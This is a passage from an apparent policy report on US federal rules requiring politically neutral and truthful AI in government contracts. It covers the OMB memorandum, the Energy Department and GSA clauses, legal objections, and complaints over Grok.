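- what the filters block, and how the developer deliberately tries to provoke biased answers
- any training done outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with the rules of another government
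- the methods and results of bias tests, and benchmark scores for qualities such as honesty and accuracy
- tools for customising the model, comparing outputs or showing sources
- changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model itself

"Another government" includes US states, so a vendor might have to disclose changes it made for a law like Colorado's. Agencies should not, where practicable, demand model weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output) or other sensitive technical data.

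The memorandum exempts national security systems, models under free open-source licences, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administration. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies must make the relevant requirements "material" to payment, which lets them terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The order first gives the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, and makes it pay the cost of removing the model after termination. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) lists other risks, including challenges from rival bidders, exclusion from future contracts and liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies for defrauding the government. The order gives members of the public no right to sue, even if a federal chatbot gives them a slanted answer.

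### The Energy Department's clause

The principles can change substantially when an agency writes them into a contract. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an instruction to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a clause requiring that a system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The clause applies to the model's behavior regardless of the developer's intent, so it covers accidental slant that the order's rule for developers would miss.

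The clause sets a softer standard for truthfulness than the order, under which models "shall be truthful". The clause calls for a system "oriented toward" accurate outputs, with documented limitations and reasonable safeguards against invented content. This standard is more realistic, since no vendor can promise that a model will never make a mistake.

The contractor must test for systematic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check compliance every year. If asked, it must also give the department summaries and describe its system prompts. If the department finds a material breach, the contractor gets a set period to correct it at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, switch off particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract.

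The clause also binds subcontractors, but it does not apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories. The department said it needed more time to work out how the policy should apply to research.

### The General Services Administration's retreat

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the government can use. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, expected GSA to write the contract language. GSA published a draft in June 2026 and received more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a coalition of contractors as saying that its members, some of whom only supply other companies'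 models, "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a data-analysis company, urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

The final clause took effect on 19 October and is much weaker on neutrality. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias.

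GSA gave up less of its own discretion. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Vendors therefore have a lighter duty but are less certain of keeping the work.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She said the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA can't abandon the requirement entirely, because the executive order still binds agencies. The clause no longer lists the principles, but it still lets the government request documentation and test methods tied to them.

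### Three hard cases

A vendor's hidden system prompt might instruct the model to present both sides of every political question. The instruction is deliberate but favours no party, so it probably isn't a "partisan or ideological" judgment under the order, though an official could object that the vendor chose which two sides count. Disclosing the prompt would be safest for the vendor, because the order treats disclosure as a way to comply with the neutrality principle. Disclosure wouldn't help under the truth-seeking principle if the prompt made the model give equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism. The Energy Department's clause is harder to apply here because its ban on disfavouring "any" viewpoint, read literally, would protect that claim, which conflicts with the clause's truth-seeking duty.

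An unintended slant, such as the pro-government lean that Waight and colleagues traced to Chinese newspaper scripts, would not breach the order's rule for developers. The Energy Department's clause would require the contractor to correct it if it was systematic and material. Under GSA's clause, the outcome would depend on whether the contractor had made reasonable efforts to avoid it, so a company that had never tested its model would be in a weaker position than one that had tested and missed the problem.

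The order is most ambiguous about a published constitution. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec both call for political fairness and are public, so they seem to be the kind of "specifications" the order refers to. But if a company published a constitution telling its model to reason from conservative principles, the exemption for accessible judgments would seem to allow the government to buy the model, while the demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" would seem to forbid it. Perhaps disclosure excuses particular judgments but not a product that is partisan throughout, though the order doesn't draw that distinction. The Energy Department's clause makes an exception only when a user explicitly asks for a perspective, so publishing the constitution probably wouldn't satisfy that clause.

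An agency would have little recourse under any of these texts over a single one-sided answer about the minimum wage. If hundreds of similar answers favored the same side, the Energy Department would have a good case, but an agency relying on the order's rule for developers would still need evidence of the developer's intent.

### The government as a customer

The main defence of the order is that the government may choose what it buys. An office that pays benefits has good reason to refuse a chatbot that campaigns for a political party, whichever party is in power. José Arrieta, a former technology chief at the Department of Health and Human Services, told Federal News Network that the memorandum "is not about banning models at all". He saw it as a way for agencies to use contracts to demand truth, provenance and accountability. The order is very different from the Texas law in *Moody* because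 a company that dislikes the terms can still sell the same model to everyone else.

But a government's freedom as a customer has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money for fighting AIDS, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded programme. A vendor could make a similar argument against the order, because it covers how a company develops a model as well as how the model behaves in government offices. Companies can fairly easily write a separate system prompt for federal users, but they usually train one model for all their customers, so if they change the training to win a contract, the public gets the changed model too.

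The objection that the order itself takes sides is strong. The order calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and defines it to include concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. It names no comparable ideas from the right. All three of its examples of bad behaviour by AI concern race or gender, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Those images were inaccurate, but a rule against changing historical facts would have covered them without naming an ideology.

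The definition could also make the two principles conflict. If an analyst asks why lenders reject Black mortgage applicants more often, a truthful answer may need to include research on discrimination. A cautious vendor might train its model to omit that research in case an official thought it promoted the idea of systemic racism. OMB's omission of "such as DEI" makes this less likely but doesn't change the executive order. Corynne McSherry of EFF similarly told Will that GSA's phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could be used to reject whatever officials decide is ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts did.

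Neither the order nor the memorandum prescribes a test. OMB gives paired political prompts as an example but doesn't specify topics, a grading method or a passing score. Since commercial models have scored above 90 percent on one paired test and below 50 percent on a stricter one, a vendor could choose a test on which its product scores well. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that this arrangement lets vendors evaluate themselves, and wants independent testing.

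The omission was partly deliberate, because the order told OMB to avoid "over-prescription". An official test would also have had to define the political centre, and many of the order's critics would object to that even more. The Pentagon went further than OMB in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

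### The complaints about Grok

Opponents of the administration have tried to use the order against Grok. In August 2025 more than 30 groups asked OMB to keep it out of federal agencies, arguing that its ideological bias made it incompatible with the order (Axios, 2025). GSA then signed an agreement making Grok available across the government. In an October letter, Public Citizen (2025) and its allies objected again, citing Senate testimony by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as an admission that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the order. According to Hickok, whose organisation joined the complaints, Kratsios also testified that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truthful are "pretty harsh".

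On the day his department published its ban on ideological tuning, Hegseth announced that Pentagon networks would give access to Grok, Defense One (2026) reported. Hickok wrote that by late March the administration had still not acted on the complaints. The administration could answer that the order gives vendors time to correct problems and that xAI had removed the offending instructions of 2025. But the groups described further failures in a later letter, and an agency would need to investigate to know whether xAI had fixed the problem.

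Neutrality terms are also harder to enforce under existing contracts, because agencies need to add them only "to the extent practicable" or before extending a contract. Hickok notes that xAI's 18-month agreement, signed in September 2025, charges each agency 42 cents, so withholding payment would put no real pressure on the company. GSA's new clause caps a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25 percent of the affected order, which would be about ten cents for a 42-cent order. Losing access to federal customers or a public finding that Grok was biased would matter much more to xAI.

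The government may be able to drop a supplier without showing that its model's answers were slanted. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a memorandum of 6 June 2026 that lets the government end contracts with technology suppliers that repeatedly act in ways "inconsistent with" administration policy. An official who disliked a model's political answers might find that power easier to use than the neutrality principle, which requires evidence of slant.
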